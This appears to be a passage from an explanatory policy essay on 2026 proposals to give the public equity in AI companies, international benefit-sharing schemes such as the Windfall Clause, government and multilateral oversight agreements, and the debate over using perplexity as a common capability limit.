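Critics of the bill question whether the public has earned these shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Private investors paid for the AI companies. DeHaven also objects that a government cannot regulate a company neutrally while owning part of it, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The government also buys from AI companies, investigates them and can sue them.

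Sanders argues that the companies also depended on a common resource, namely other people's writing, art and conversation. If contributing to that resource is enough to create a claim, it is hard to see why only Americans should have one. The models learned from text by people all over the world, but the bill would pay only the American public.

The size threshold is another problem, because a company would lose half its equity once its AI sales passed $200 million. A growing company would have good reason to stay below that limit or to sell itself before crossing it. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that the tax would probably reach well beyond the industry's leaders.

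Half was the most common demand in many of the bargaining experiments, but it is also roughly what the public would need for a veto, which Sanders says he wants. The 50 percent figure is therefore not proof of a focal point. OpenAI's 5 percent is also a round number, but it may be the most that companies were willing to offer. Industry supporters had already been considering stakes of 1 to 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026).

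### The positions of Trump and the companies

President Trump endorsed the general idea of public stakes in AI in early June without naming a percentage. He told reporters that the stakes would make Americans partners in the AI boom, and that people would like AI better if they benefited from it. His argument rests less on what the public has contributed than on the size of the expected gains and the industry's need for public support. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that Trump was discussing voluntary stakes, while Sanders would make them compulsory.

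Trump's advisers disagreed about who should hold the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, individual investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a fund. The accounts would give the shares to particular people, whereas a fund would let later governments decide who benefits.

The administration set a precedent in August 2025, when it converted government grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, at a price of $8.9 billion. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) counts deals with more than two dozen companies since then. It supports public ownership but objects that the public had almost no say in the decisions. The Intel deal is an imperfect model for AI companies because Intel received public money for its shares. A similar stake in a much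 more valuable AI company would cost far more, and a compulsory transfer would need a law.

OpenAI wants other companies to give up the same percentage, but few have shown interest. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea in June, Semafor reported. Altman told Sanders that he also wanted the public to hold equity but could not support 50 percent, according to Fortune (2026). In July, a source told Freifeld and Alper of Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake.

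Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, bases its proposals on how high unemployment rises. At about 5 percent, it proposes expanding individual investment accounts and letting them hold stakes in AI companies, which current rules do not allow. At 10 percent, the priority is better unemployment insurance. It suggests that the country might need basic income, sovereign wealth funds or ways of sharing equity only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Under this plan, the public's claim is based on need and grows with the harm AI does to workers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, which would share income without sharing ownership.

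Sanders's summary cites Anthropic as having proposed national wealth funds. But the Anthropic page it cites lists ideas that the company says do not necessarily represent its positions, so the two sides are further apart than the summary implies.

None of these plans was close to becoming law when its supporters proposed it. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's talks were very preliminary and that a deal would probably require an act of Congress. Roll Call described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026) reported that by October progressives were already considering how they might use the government's stakes in private companies, looking ahead to 2028.

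Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. At that price, 5 percent of the company would be worth $88 billion and half would be worth $875 billion. A compulsory transfer would now take shares from ordinary investors and pension funds as well as from founders and early backers.

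### What people say about who should be in charge

Researchers have surveyed people about trust and regulation more often than about how to divide ownership. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), asking how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's best interests. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and about half had that much in the US military. Fewer had that much confidence in technology companies or the federal government. The survey took place more than four years before most people had used a chatbot, so its figures may be a poor guide to current opinion.

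In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough and 21 percent said too far (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The question does not measure views on public ownership, because someone can want strict rules for AI companies and still oppose the government owning them, as DeHaven's objection shows.

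Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government and 53 percent trusted the European Union. Fewer trusted the two countries with the leading AI industries, with 37 percent trusting the United States and 27 percent trusting China. Trust in people's own government ranged from 89 percent in India to about 22 percent in Greece, and was 44 percent in the United States.

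### Sharing the gains between countries

The American ownership plans would leave out most of the world's population. An earlier proposal, the Windfall Clause, tried to include everyone. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The promise would apply only if a company's annual profits became large relative to the output of the whole world economy. The report gave this schedule as an illustration:

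| Profits as a share of world output | Portion of profits in this band given away |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company makes a profit of $2 trillion. It gives nothing from the first $100 billion, 1 percent of the next $900 billion and 20 percent of the remaining $1 trillion. In total it gives $209 billion, or about a tenth of its profit.

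The moral argument for the clause is that a technology that could transform everyone's life should benefit everyone. There is also a practical reason to make the promise early, because a company gives up little by agreeing when it thinks it will probably never earn such profits, but would give up a great deal if it already had them. The clause shares money but leaves ownership and control with the company. Its schedule sets how much a company gives, but not how countries would divide the proceeds.

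OpenAI set a related limit in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. It removed the cap in its 2025 reorganisation, when the nonprofit took ordinary equity instead. This shows one weakness of early promises, which is that the company may renegotiate them as large profits become more likely.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes sharing ownership of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Private companies would develop AGI within rules set by their host government, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares in those companies. Ownership would be divided in proportion to how much each investor put in, at the market price.

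Bostrom's model needs fewer new institutions than a joint international project would, because company law and stock markets already exist. Foreign governments with large shareholdings might have less reason to fear another country's success. But people with no savings would get nothing unless someone bought shares for them, and a country that invests late would pay more for the same stake. Shareholders would also depend on the host government to respect their rights once the technology became strategically important. Public listings such as Anthropic's move part of the industry towards this model, but do not guarantee that investors from every country can buy shares or have much influence.

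Other plans would share access to the technology as well as money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the financial proceeds. A country that receives computing power can develop its own models, while one that receives only access depends on the provider to keep supplying it. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the United Nations advisory body on AI similarly recommended a global fund to help countries that lack computing power, data and expertise. The fund would allocate resources by need, so the largest shares would go to the countries with the least capacity. This conflicts with Bostrom's rule, under which the countries with the most money to invest would receive the most.

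The companies have said less about sharing with other countries. Anthropic says the principles behind its economic framework should be global, but its specific recommendations are for the United States. OpenAI's proposed fund is for American citizens.

### Agreements about control

The US government can influence AI companies without owning shares in them. In June 2026, it placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, then lifted them after intense negotiations. It also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, NBC Palm Springs reports. OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake became public days later. If the government accepted a stake, it would have a financial interest in the releases it was reviewing. That might make it more careful about the company's long-term value, or more reluctant to delay a profitable model.

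Anthropic has called for governments to have formal authority to block dangerous deployments. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic also opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the one Anthropic has proposed. Companies that accept public control may therefore still disagree with the White House about which level of government should exercise it.

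In September, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

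The six companies have the same duties, whatever their size. They keep control over development but accept outside checks on how they use that control. The arrangement depends on the government's authority and, because the commitments are voluntary, on the companies' consent. The six do not include Microsoft or any Chinese company.

In November, a different group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

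OpenAI and Anthropic joined both efforts, Google and Meta joined only the American one, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. The Paris Call gives its members common procedures but does not specify who may stop a company that breaks them. That makes it easier to sign, but it does little to divide control.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The case for including every country is that AI accidents and misuse can cross borders, so people may bear the risks even if their country has no AI industry. Guterres's call does not settle how votes would work. One vote per country would give small states much more influence than votes weighted by population, and a veto for the two leading AI powers would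 let either one block action.

Altman has proposed a different US-led forum to set international standards. He wrote in the *Financial Times* around the time of the equity offer that companies should develop the technology but that citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules. Under American leadership, however, people in other countries could not vote for the representatives with the most influence.

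### A common measure of capability

Companies that agree to slow down still need to know when they have reached the limit. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies set evolving limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

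Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If a passage has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is attractive to negotiators because it reduces a model's performance to one number that a computer can calculate without a human judge.

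Companies would still have to agree on how to calculate perplexity. Suppose two models assign the same total probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰, to a passage of 100 characters. If one splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their perplexities are 32 and 16, although neither predicts the passage better. The companies can fix this by calculating perplexity per character, which gives both models the same score.

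Choosing the text is harder. When OpenAI published its own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), it tested its models on its own code. Other companies cannot reproduce that test without seeing the code, but if OpenAI released the code, they could train on it and improve their scores without becoming much more capable. An independent body could keep a secret test set if the companies trusted it with access to their models.

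In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published four days after the proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objected that perplexity, the proposed measure, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long projects without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more powerful in the ways that worried people.

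Kaplan still published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with others on measurement. The disagreement is partly about whether a number that everyone can calculate is useful if it does not track the danger closely. The choice of measure may also affect the companies differently, because a perplexity limit would first constrain the company whose models predict text best, while a limit on practical tasks would first constrain the company with the strongest agents.

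Training computation is an older alternative. A 2025 California law on advanced AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Sanders's bill would have the Commerce Department adjust a computing threshold every year. But Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Better training methods had let Anthropic do more with the same computation. A combination of perplexity, computation and practical tests would be harder to game, but companies would have to agree on how much each should count.
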